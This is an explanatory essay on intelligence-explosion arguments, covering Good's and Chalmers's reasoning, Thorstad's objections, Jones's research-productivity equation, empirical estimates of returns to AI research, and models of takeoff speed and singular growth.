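# Intelligence-explosion arguments and the limits of human numbers

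## What the intelligence-explosion argument claims

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical surge in the progress of artificial intelligence that begins when AI systems take over the work of improving AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines it as an acceleration that packs years of advances into months or less. Mathematicians and philosophers have discussed the idea since the 1960s, for most of that time as a thought experiment. It has become a practical question because the companies that build the most capable AI systems now leave most of their programming to those systems.

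The argument in its full form joins four claims:

1. AI systems come to do the work of AI researchers.
2. Each improvement they make speeds up the next, so progress accelerates.
3. The developer who gets there first gains a lead that rivals cannot close.
4. The lead turns into labour and force that no human group could match.

Any of these claims can be false even if the others are true. AI systems might write all the code but lack the judgement to decide what is worth trying. Automation might be complete and progress might still slow down because good ideas have become scarce. Five companies might accelerate at the same pace, so that none gets ahead. A company with an enormous lead in software might still have to wait for factories, laboratory results and building permits. Someone can therefore think the first two claims are likely and the last is far-fetched, and many people who work on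 the subject do lean different ways on acceleration and power.

### Good's passage and the premise it leaves out

The argument goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the British statistician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humanity need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

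Good's definition implies that the machine could design better machines, but it doesn't imply an explosion. The first machine may be able to design only a slightly better one, and each later improvement may be smaller. An explosion requires each gain to make the next at least as easy, and Good gives no reason to believe that it would.

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument in numbered steps and named this premise, its most crucial assumption, the "proportionality thesis": an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each system can build a successor 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold gain. To show how the thesis could fail, Chalmers supposes that a 10 per cent gain yields only 5 per cent at the next generation, then 2.5 per cent,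 halving each time. Both series fit Good's description of machines that design better machines, but the gains in the second total only about 21 per cent, even though they never stop.

Chalmers did not think this defeated the argument, because the thesis only has to hold for one type of system, and only for enough generations to get far past human ability. The dispute is about whether it would hold for that long.

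David Thorstad, another philosopher, doubts it. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting the fish back. The easy catches go first, and each later catch takes longer. Other fields have followed this pattern. American regulators approved more than forty new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. The productivity of chip research fell eighteen-fold from 1971 to 2014, and computer chips kept improving at a steady pace because companies kept adding researchers and money.

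This evidence counts strongly against Good's word "unquestionably" but less strongly against the explosion itself. Once AI can do AI research, a better AI system enlarges the research workforce, which a better drug does not do. The open question is whether that workforce grows faster than the problems get harder. This comparison can be stated exactly in mathematical terms, and economists have begun to estimate the quantities in it. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) name two separate ways Good's conclusion can fail. One is diminishing returns of the kind Thorstad describes, and the other is bottlenecks, where one scarce input limits the feedback loop however good the AI becomes.

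### What it means to automate AI research

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A program sets these numbers automatically during training. It feeds the model huge quantities of text, compares the model's prediction of each next word or word fragment with the real one, and adjusts the numbers to make the predictions slightly more accurate. The largest training runs use many thousands of specialised chips and, as Chan and colleagues note, can last three months or more.

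The next stage is post-training, in which developers refine the model for particular kinds of work. For instance, they let it attempt programming problems and reinforce whatever led to a working solution. Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of an international expert review, reports that recent improvements have come increasingly from this stage. Developers then test the model on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. One benchmark, SWE-bench, consists of real bug reports from open-source software, and a repair counts only if it passes the project's own tests. After that, the company puts the model to use, which engineers call inference.

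All of this takes computing power, or compute. Training compute builds a model, experimental compute tests research ideas, and inference compute runs finished models, and all three compete for the same chips. Copying a finished model costs almost nothing, but the number of copies a company can run at once depends on its chips and on how much compute each copy needs.

People do two kinds of work in this process. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, separates engineering (writing code, keeping the infrastructure running, monitoring training) from research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next). In a typical piece of research, someone might suspect that a change to the training procedure would save compute. The researcher codes the change, trains one small model with it and one without, compares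 them, and judges whether the benefit would hold in a model a thousand times larger. Most such ideas fail. Those that succeed raise algorithmic efficiency, meaning that a given level of ability takes less compute to reach. Great discoveries are rare, and Anthropic describes most progress as scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again.

Anthropic measures the automation of such work against the stages of an employee's career. A beginner receives a task that someone else has specified, such as repairing a broken export button. A more experienced engineer receives a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under load, and works out the method. The most senior people decide which problems deserve attention. Anthropic reports that Claude handles much of the work at the first two levels but has large gaps at the third. OpenAI uses a similar set of levels. Help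 Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported in September 2026 that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI's target for a full automated researcher is March 2028.

### Three meanings of recursive self-improvement

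AI improving AI is usually called recursive self-improvement, a term that causes confusion because people define it differently. Two researchers at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, sorted the current definitions in a note (METR, 2026). Some people, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, apply the term to any feedback in which a model's abilities help to make better models. Anthropic reserves it for full automation, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor, and adds that "we are not there yet". Others, such as the researcher Nathan Lambert, require faster-than-exponential growth, in which the time a quantity takes to double keeps shrinking instead of staying constant.

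Computers have helped to design better computers for decades, so by the loosest of these definitions recursive self-improvement is already under way, and that is little help in predicting the future. Either of the other two definitions can be met without the other. A company could remove every human from its research and see progress continue at a steady rate or fade, while another could keep its scientists and still see the doublings come faster. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, records that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has used the term in two senses: a "maximalist" one, the autonomous successor, and a "prosaic" one, a compounding speed-up in the productivity of AI companies.

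Cunningham and colleagues stopped using the term "recursive self-improvement" for technical purposes. They ask instead about self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human staff, compute or other outside inputs. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the mathematical extreme in which capabilities go to infinity in finite time. This is a far stricter standard than that of Chan and colleagues, who define it as years of progress compressed into months. Defining recursive self-improvement broadly, as AI systems helping to build more capable successors, has the advantage of leaving it to evidence whether people drop out of the process and whether it accelerates.

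### Software, chip design and chip production

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three routes by which AI can feed back into its own development, and they differ greatly in speed.

In the software loop, AI systems improve algorithms, training data and code. The main delay is training a new model, which takes about three months. Post-training refinements take much less time. An explosion produced by this loop alone, with the stock of chips held fixed, would be a software-driven intelligence explosion.

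The chip-design loop consists of the research and engineering that human staff now do at companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, and TSMC, which manufactures them. A new design can go into production within weeks, but the new chips matter only once there are many of them. Davidson and colleagues estimate from the growth of Nvidia's sales that making as many chips as already exist would take roughly a year.

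In the chip-production loop, AI-controlled robots would mine the materials, build the factories and operate them. This loop is the slowest because a new chip factory takes years to build.

Davidson and colleagues expect automation to arrive in the same order. Software work is entirely digital, and AI companies can observe their own employees doing it. Much chip-making knowledge passes from master to apprentice inside other firms, so AI companies cannot easily collect it as training data. Chip production also needs advanced robots, which have developed slowly.

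The software loop is the fastest but the least certain to accelerate. Davidson and colleagues give about even odds that software alone could sustain accelerating progress once AI does all the research. They give about 75 per cent for software and chip design together, and about 90 per cent for all three loops. These are judgements informed by scattered data, and they leave out regulation and war. The ordering is easier to defend than the figures, because doubling the number of robots roughly doubles how many more they can build, while nobody knows how many good algorithms remain to be found.

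Who would benefit also depends on which loop drives the explosion. An explosion in software would favour whoever owns the chips and the algorithms, most likely a company in the United States. One that needed better chips would also involve Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, and one that needed new factories might favour China or the Gulf states. The idea that a single developer could leave the rest of the world behind therefore depends heavily on a software explosion, which has even odds of happening.

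### From a lead to power

No one has ever been able to rule through a large technical lead alone, because rulers and companies have always needed many people to work, build and fight for them. People are few, think at a fixed speed, cannot be copied and must be persuaded to cooperate. The last part of the argument is that a sufficiently advanced AI would escape these human-scale constraints. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold. Chan and colleagues estimate that after full automation, even today's pace of efficiency gains would expand an AI company's automated research workforce by the same factor in months or years.

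Proponents of the argument claim that governments, companies and rival states can restrain one another only as long as none of them is far cleverer and more effective than the others, and that an actor able to automate the main functions of a state would need fewer people to agree to what it did. The most extreme case is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination.

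Chalmers had already noted a gap in the argument, which is that the self-improving ability may be a narrow one, such as programming, while power comes from other abilities, such as making weapons or organising an economy. That ability could grow explosively without the others, and whether each of them would rise with it is a separate factual question. Cunningham and colleagues raise the same worry about present systems, which could become superb at AI research benchmarks without improving as much at the rest of the economy's work.

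### Where opinion stands

The paper by Chan and colleagues, published in September 2026, is the clearest sign of how widely the idea has spread. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for the research behind today's AI, along with OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Microsoft's chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They expect AI systems to automate most AI research and development within a few years, and possibly all of it. They conclude that there is "a coherent pathway" to a software-driven explosion consistent with the evidence so far. They judge that the productivity gains from AI are still below the threshold for such an explosion, though newer systems are probably getting close.

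Some of the authors have gone further individually. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in May that Clark saw a more than 60 per cent chance that an AI model would fully train its successor by the end of 2028. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported that Pachocki called in September for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

Several signatories work for companies that profit from high expectations of AI, and others had already argued that an explosion was possible, so the list is not a representative sample of the field. In 2024, Thorstad wrote that only "a nontrivial minority" of AI researchers supported the singularity hypothesis. But under that hypothesis, machines become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people through long-sustained growth. A burst that compressed several years of progress into a few months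 and then subsided would meet Chan and colleagues' definition without contradicting Thorstad.

Chan and colleagues think diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion, but they acknowledge that this view rests on limited data and simplified models. They call the evidence on compute mixed, because nobody has established whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. They have no empirical data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate, and no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow the loop. They are also not sure that even generally superhuman AI would speed up other technology very much, given the time that experiments and supply chains take, or that rivals would fail to catch up. Much of the missing information exists only inside AI companies, including how they divide their research budgets between staff, experiments and running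 models. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making the companies report it.

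## The feedback loop and the condition for acceleration

Economists use an equation from growth theory to compare the growth of an automated research workforce with the growing difficulty of its work. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995, when the number of researchers had risen enormously but economic growth had not sped up.

### Jones's equation

The equation gives the speed at which research improves a technology:

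dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of the technology. For AI, this usually means algorithmic efficiency, so A doubles when reaching a given level of ability takes half as much compute. dA/dt is the rate at which A rises. L is the amount of research labour, and δ (delta) is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. In practice, they duplicate each other's work and get in each other's way, which the philosopher Toby Ord calls the stepping-on-toes effect in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Economists therefore usually assume that λ is at most 1. With λ at 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by about 52 per cent, and ten times as many researchers make progress about four times as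 fast.

The exponent β (beta) captures how quickly ideas get harder to find, which Ord calls fishing out. Its role is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the absolute rate of improvement into a percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ L^λ A^(−β)

With β at 0.4, the growth rate that a fixed staff can achieve falls by 24 per cent each time A doubles. Ideas get "harder to find" only in the sense that the same percentage gain takes more work. The absolute gain per researcher still rises with A as long as β is below 1. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) admit in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that a more accurate title would have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

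A fixed staff therefore produces slower and slower growth whenever β is above zero. To keep growth constant, L has to rise fast enough for L^λ to cancel out A^(−β). The technology then grows λ/β times as fast as research effort. Economists call λ/β the returns to research effort, or r. In steady growth, it is the number of times the technology doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Jones argued that growth had been steady in the past because technology allowed the population to keep growing, and a larger population contains more researchers.

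### When AI supplies the labour

Now suppose that AI systems do all of the research. The amount of labour then depends on how much compute they have and how efficiently they use it:

L = C·A

Here C is the compute available for running AI researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate roughly ten trillion tokens (words or word fragments) a day. AI systems produced about half a million tokens in research tasks lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a workforce equivalent to about 20 million researchers. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that AI systems with expert research ability would cost no more to run than today's systems. Doubling A again would let the same chips do twice as much research work, equivalent to about 40 million researchers.

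Putting C·A in place of L in Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δ (C·A)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by A again gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

If compute is fixed, only A changes on the right-hand side. When λ is larger than β, the exponent is positive, and growth speeds up as A rises. When they are equal, growth is constant, and when λ is smaller, growth slows down. Growth therefore accelerates only if r = λ/β is above 1.

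Ord's paper uses r for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β. This exponent passes 1 at the same point as λ/β, but elsewhere the two usually differ. When λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, for example, λ/β is 1.5 and Ord's exponent is 1.2.

With those values, the growth rate is proportional to A^0.2, so each doubling of A multiplies it by 2^0.2, or about 1.15. The next doubling therefore takes only 0.87 times as long. With λ at 0.4 and β at 0.5, the growth rate is proportional to A^(−0.1), and each doubling takes 1.07 times as long as the one before. The differences look small, but they compound. If the first doubling takes a year, the next nine go as follows:

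| λ | β | r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 10.4 months | 6.9 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 12.9 months | 15.8 months | 22.4 months | 13.9 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. It reaches that level in all three cases, and progress never stops, even in the last one.

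Cunningham and colleagues derive the same condition by adding up the routes through which A affects its own improvement. They measure each route by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 per cent change in another. The direct route has an elasticity of 1−β, and the route through AI labour has an elasticity of λ. Progress accelerates when the two add up to more than 1, which means that λ exceeds β. Their version does not assume that the elasticities stay constant, so progress might accelerate for a while and then slow as some input becomes scarce. Their rough calibration puts the present loop below the threshold.

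### A burst without lasting acceleration

Whether r is above or below 1 determines only whether growth speeds up or slows down after automation. Automation itself could cause a large jump, so an r below 1 does not rule out an explosion.

In the slowing case from the table, λ is 0.4 and β is 0.5. If automation made the research workforce a thousand times larger overnight, the growth rate would rise about sixteenfold. It would then fall by about 7 per cent with each doubling of A, so after ten doublings it would still be eight times what it was before automation. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that software efficiency currently doubles every 4.5 months. Starting from that pace, the ten doublings would take about four months instead of nearly four years. This would meet their definition of an intelligence explosion, even though r is below 1 throughout.

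This result is also a good reason to distrust the equation when the workforce grows very suddenly. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, point out that the equation sets no limit on how much research can happen in parallel, so with enough researchers it predicts almost unlimited progress in five minutes. Real researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a different equation in which the current level of software limits how much a sudden increase in research effort can achieve. His equation is more realistic, but Ho and Whitfill note that it is harder to estimate from data.

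### Chips, crops and the wider economy

The best-known evidence on diminishing returns comes from Bloom and colleagues, who measured research productivity in many fields. They divided research spending by the wages of highly skilled workers to get an effective number of researchers, then compared that number with the growth rate of whatever the research was meant to improve. For the American economy as a whole, research effort rose 23-fold from the 1930s to the 2000s while research productivity fell by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years. Research productivity also fell in more than 85 per cent of the firms they studied.

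Falling research productivity does not by itself mean that r is below 1, so these figures do not rule out acceleration. Productivity falls whenever β is above zero and research effort keeps growing, and it falls faster when effort grows faster. Bloom and colleagues therefore also estimate β, assuming that λ is 1, which makes r equal to 1/β.

For the whole economy β is 3.4, which makes r about 0.3. For corn, two ways of counting the relevant research give β values of 4.5 and 7.2, so r is roughly 0.14 to 0.22. For soybeans and wheat, r is not much higher. But for computer chips β is only 0.2, which makes r about 5. Chip research effort doubled about four times between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled more than twenty times.

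Chip research has had one of the most famous declines in research productivity, yet its diminishing returns are some of the mildest on record. Bloom and colleagues explain that its productivity fell so much because demand for better chips was strong enough to justify an enormous expansion of research. Progress in chips did not explode, because denser chips did not add researchers in proportion to their density. If they had, an r of 5 would have been more than enough to make that happen.

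Bloom and colleagues measure research by total spending, which pays for equipment as well as people. In a software-driven explosion, labour grows while the stock of chips stays fixed. Chan and colleagues note that r is lower when only labour increases, so the figure for chips does not apply directly to software.

Some economists also question whether Bloom and colleagues' data can support such precise figures. In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) re-analysed the numbers for the American economy from 1948 to 2014. Productivity grew by 1.41 per cent a year and research effort by 5.15 per cent, so simple division gives an r of 0.27, and a more elaborate statistical model gives about 0.25. But the two series rise together so closely, with a correlation of 0.974, that 67 years of data contain only about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent observations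 would. At the usual level of statistical significance, they could not reject the hypothesis that λ is zero, which would mean research effort has no effect on productivity. Anyone who rejects that hypothesis, as most people do, has to rely on other evidence.

### Estimates for software

Software should be a better guide to AI than corn is, and the cleanest data come from chess. Erdil and colleagues studied Stockfish, an open-source chess program that volunteers have improved continually since 2013. They converted gains in playing strength into gains in efficiency, treating about 99 rating points as equivalent to doubling the computing power. They measured research effort by the number of test runs per day on the project's shared testing platform. Research effort and progress moved together much less closely than in the economic data, so λ and β were easier to separate. Erdil and colleagues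 estimated r at about 0.83, slightly too low for acceleration.

Stockfish has clear measures of progress, but it is a narrow case. Its research input consists of tests, which are closer to experimental compute than to researchers' labour. Its largest jump came in 2020, when the program adopted a small neural network to evaluate positions. That idea drew on outside research, which a count of Stockfish tests does not include.

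Ho and Whitfill applied similar methods to computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own attempts. They used the number of papers published in each area as a stand-in for research effort, and measured output with existing estimates of how quickly software efficiency had improved. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold. The 90 per cent interval is 1.07 to 3.21 for language models, but 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71 for the other two areas, where progress could therefore also be slowing.

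There are several reasons to treat these estimates as weak evidence:

- **Output:** Ho and Whitfill had only one average growth rate for each area, not a record of progress over time, and they had to assume that progress had been steady.
- **Research effort:** The count of language-model papers leaves out work in other areas, although modern language models use a technique called residual connections that owes much to computer vision. Adding the neighbouring areas would bring in many irrelevant papers.
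- **Computing power:** The amount of compute used in AI grew very quickly over the same period. Chan and colleagues warn that some apparent software gains may only have been possible because of it. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when compute is plentiful and fairly small ones when it is scarce. This would make the estimates of r too high.
- **Missing improvements:** Most estimates ignore progress in post-training and in the tools that AI systems use, which would make them too low.

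Ho and Whitfill also tried a different measure of research effort, based on OpenAI's staff and compute since late 2022. Each year, staff grew about 2.3-fold and compute about 3.7-fold, while software efficiency in the field roughly tripled. They gave compute a weight of two-thirds, roughly its share of research spending. This gives an r of about 0.96, just under the threshold of 1. But this measure omits the academic research that OpenAI draws on. Academic staff and compute have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would raise r. However, compute stays fixed in a software-driven explosion, and adjusting for that would put all of Ho and Whitfill's estimates below 1.

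If labour is all that matters, the data on AI therefore lean slightly towards an r above 1, though a reasonable person could conclude from the same data that progress will slow. The data fairly convincingly rule out an r for software as low as corn's, which is near 0.2.

This is consistent with an older finding that software progress does not accelerate by itself, for which Cunningham and colleagues cite Erdil and colleagues, along with Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). That finding applies to a research workforce of constant size, for which any β above zero slows progress. It leaves open what happens when the workforce grows with the software.

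### How fast the acceleration could be

Chan and colleagues calculate what Ho and Whitfill's estimates would imply if they held after full automation and nothing else slowed progress. The averages over the three areas are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so λ−β is 0.39. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. A tenfold increase in the growth rate takes about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine. If the first takes 4.5 months, all nine take about 17 months. By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

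The calculation depends heavily on the individual values of λ and β, which are harder to estimate than their ratio. The condition for acceleration depends only on the ratio. Ho and Whitfill themselves call the estimates of λ unrealistic. A λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, although duplicated effort should make the increase smaller than that.

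With r still at about 1.39, lowering λ to 1 stretches the 17 months to about 23, and lowering it to 0.6 stretches them to about three years. The starting pace matters just as much. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which is a doubling of training efficiency every nine months. Starting from a doubling time of nine months instead of 4.5 would double all of these times.

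Reaching a tenfold pace in three or even six years would still be extraordinary, but it would leave governments and rival companies far more time to react than reaching it in 17 months would.

The calculation also can't be extended indefinitely. If each doubling took 76 per cent as long as the last, infinitely many doublings would fit into the two months after the ninth. Chan and colleagues say this is impossible, because hardware can only run so fast and some problems can't be solved until others are. Even well before that point, the equation ignores generation time, the delay between one AI system and the improved system it helps to build.

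### Chalmers and Thorstad in terms of r

In this equation, the closest counterpart to Chalmers's proportionality thesis, that more intelligence always brings proportionately more ability to design intelligent systems, is r = 1. Each generation improves on the last by the same percentage, and if every generation takes equally long, progress is exponential. AI would eventually leave human ability far behind, but the percentage growth rate would not increase.

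The thesis is stronger than it needs to be to support the conclusion that machines will far surpass people. In the table's slowing case, with r at 0.8, software efficiency still reaches a hundred times its starting level after about eight years, compared with just over six and a half at a steady pace. Chalmers's own example of failure, in which the gains keep halving and soon come to almost nothing, would require a ceiling, which is much more drastic than an r below 1. A ceiling must exist because computation has physical limits, and Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1, but nobody knows how far away that point is.

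Thorstad's fishing pond corresponds to β, and he is right that β is above zero almost everywhere anyone has measured it. But β prevents acceleration only if it is larger than λ. One of his main examples, the eighteen-fold fall in the productivity of chip research, comes from the field where Bloom and colleagues found an r of about 5. Ideas in that field became harder to find, but so slowly that a workforce growing in step with the technology would have outpaced the decline. The figures for crops and the whole economy support Thorstad much better. With an r of 0.2 or 0.3, even complete automation would not produce lasting acceleration.

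Thorstad replies, with good reason, that an r above 1 today may not last. The estimates for AI come from a young field that may still be making its easiest discoveries. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in some areas of cancer treatment rose for about a decade from 1975 before falling. If AI followed the same pattern, estimates from its early years would be too optimistic about later ones. That would matter less for a short burst of growth than for the prolonged growth Thorstad has in mind.

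### More researchers or better ones

In the standard model of an intelligence explosion, AI systems do more work but do not become more intelligent. If A is the efficiency with which AI systems run, doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much work of the same quality. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion". He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and would presumably do so whenever that worked better.

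That is only right if extra copies of the same AI system are useful. Ho and Whitfill remark that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would probably achieve very little. Chan and colleagues similarly argue that a huge number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius. If so, the model overstates the value of running more copies and understates the value of building better systems.

The condition for acceleration depends on which kind of efficiency improves. When AI systems need less compute to run, the number of AI researchers rises in exact proportion. But the existing estimates of r for AI concern training efficiency, which lets a company build a more capable system with the same chips, and nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a more capable system is worth. Ho and Whitfill therefore assume that effective labour rises in proportion to A^c, where c is an unknown constant.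 The condition then becomes c·λ > β, or r > 1/c. If c were 0.5, r would have to be above 2, higher than any of their central estimates. If c were 2, r would only have to be above 0.5, and even the chess estimate would easily meet the condition.

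## How sudden a takeoff could be

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Estimates range from days to decades, even among people who agree that AI research would accelerate. They disagree partly because they measure different things and partly because they assume different generation times (how long one generation of AI takes to develop the next).

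### Definitions of fast and slow

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by the clock. A fast one takes minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. He expressed the speed as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. In Jones's equation for percentage growth, L^λ corresponds to optimisation power and A^β to recalcitrance. The ratio of the two is a sensible way to organise the question, but nobody can test it without choosing units for intelligence and effort.

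In *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test that needs only economic statistics. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He explained that the dispute is mostly about what happens before anyone builds very powerful AI, and he expected weaker systems to have transformed the world by then. Even a slow takeoff would be far faster than current growth. World output now grows by nearly 3 per cent a year and doubles about every 25 years, while doubling in four years requires growth of 19 per cent a year.

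The test can also give a misleading answer. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* describes a world where AI improves gradually but makes up too little of the economy to affect total output until late. Suppose that AI output is added to an economy that is otherwise not growing. If AI output triples every year, world output first doubles within a year when AI grows from the size of the rest of the economy to three times that size. Output almost doubled over the previous four years, and a little ordinary growth would complete that doubling, so the takeoff counts as slow. If AI output grows tenfold every year, the one-year doubling begins when AI is only an eighth the size of the rest of the economy. Output grew by only about 12 per cent over the previous four years, so the takeoff counts as fast even if the technology improved smoothly.

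The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) estimates that the revenue of leading AI companies grows about 4.1-fold a year. If AI output kept growing that fast until it rivalled the rest of the economy, the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's test.

A takeoff is continuous if each new system is only a little better than the one before. One measure of this is how many years of progress, at the previous pace, a single new system delivers. A continuous takeoff can still be fast, with a hundred small improvements in a month. People would see each step coming but might have no time to respond.

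### Economic history as a prior

Christiano based his expectation partly on past economic growth. In *Hyperbolic growth*, he lists how long each doubling of economic output took since the year 0: about 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The doublings since 1975 have taken 20 years or more. No doubling in this history took less than a third as long as the one before. If that pattern holds, a four-year doubling should come before a one-year doubling.

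The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo looked for exceptions and described a near miss after 1300, when output doubled in 300 years although it had not doubled in the previous 1,200. But output had doubled within the 1,200 years ending in 1200 and then declined, so some of the growth after 1300 was probably recovery.

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* adds that British GDP rose smoothly through the Industrial Revolution, and that most inventions come after slightly worse versions of the same thing. The Hiroshima bomb was one exception. It weighed about four tonnes and released as much energy as roughly 15,000 tonnes of TNT, thousands of times more per kilogram than conventional explosives. Sudden jumps are therefore uncommon but possible, and a new physical principle can cause one.

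These doublings are better evidence that a takeoff would be continuous than that it would be slow. People did all the research behind them, and automation would remove the limit set by human numbers. The pattern also broke in the 1970s, when growth stopped accelerating. Going straight from today's 25-year doubling to a four-year one would be a sixfold drop in doubling time, twice as sharp as any in Christiano's list. Even his slow takeoff would therefore need either a break with history or some intermediate doublings first.

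### Exponential, faster-than-exponential and singular growth

Growth is faster than exponential when the percentage growth rate keeps rising. It is singular if it also reaches infinity at a definite date. Nobody expects infinite intelligence, but in a model with singular growth, more and more progress happens in less and less time as that date approaches, until something the model leaves out slows growth.

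Economists' models tend to merge the two. In equations of Jones's type, dA/dt = k·A^p, any p above 1 produces a singularity. Ord shows that this comes from the choice of equation. He replaces the power with an arbitrary function, dA/dt = f(A), and adds up the time that each small gain takes:

time to reach infinity = ∫ dA / f(A), from the starting level upwards

If f(A) is A², growth is singular, meaning that A reaches infinity in a finite time. If f(A) is A·log(A), the percentage growth rate still rises forever, but A never reaches infinity in a finite time. It grows as a double exponential, an exponential whose exponent also grows exponentially. In continuous equations, only a narrow range of cases like this lies between exponential and singular growth.

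They become normal once improvement happens in rounds. A better training method does nothing for AI research until there is a working system that uses it. If A_n is the level after n rounds, then:

A_(n+1) = A_n + f(A_n)

Each round adds a finite amount, so growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if infinitely many rounds fit into that time. The sum of the generation times, T_1 + T_2 + T_3 + …, must therefore be finite. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve completing infinitely many steps. The gains must also add up without limit. Growth is singular exactly when both conditions hold.

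A singularity, in the sense of infinitely many rounds of improvement in a finite time, requires the rounds to shorten quickly enough. If they take 1 year, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total grows without limit. If the nth round takes 1/n² years, the total is only about 1.6 years. Any fixed minimum length for a round, even one second, rules out a singularity.

Ord gives two examples to show how little the size of the gains matters to whether A reaches infinity in a finite time. In the first, the nth round takes 1/n of a unit of time and multiplies A by 2^A. A grows extremely fast but is still finite at any given time. In the second, the rounds shorten slightly faster, with the nth taking 1/n^1.01 of a unit, and the nth round adds only 1/n to A, yet A reaches infinity in a finite time.

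The examples also show that whether a system reaches a singularity is a poor measure of its danger. If time is measured in years and A starts at 1, the first system's A grows past a 600-digit number in just over two years. The second system takes about a century to reach its singularity and barely improves for most of that time. Ord warns that even a tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would bring a decade of progress every year.

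Sometimes even a real singularity means little. If A measures how long a system works between mistakes on some set of tasks, it goes to infinity when the system stops making mistakes on them. The system would then be perfectly reliable at one kind of work, but it might still lack creativity or learn slowly.

### Solomonoff's four years

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff worked out a simple case in 1985, which Ord retells. Suppose that AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and that the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers now think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, then half a year, and so on:

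2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

After four years, computing speed is infinite. Now suppose that no round can take less than three months. The first four rounds are unchanged, but every later one also takes three months:

| Time since the start | Rounds keep halving | No round under three months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 times as fast | 2 times as fast |
| 3 years | 4 times | 4 times |
| 3.5 years | 8 times | 8 times |
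| 4 years | infinite | 32 times |
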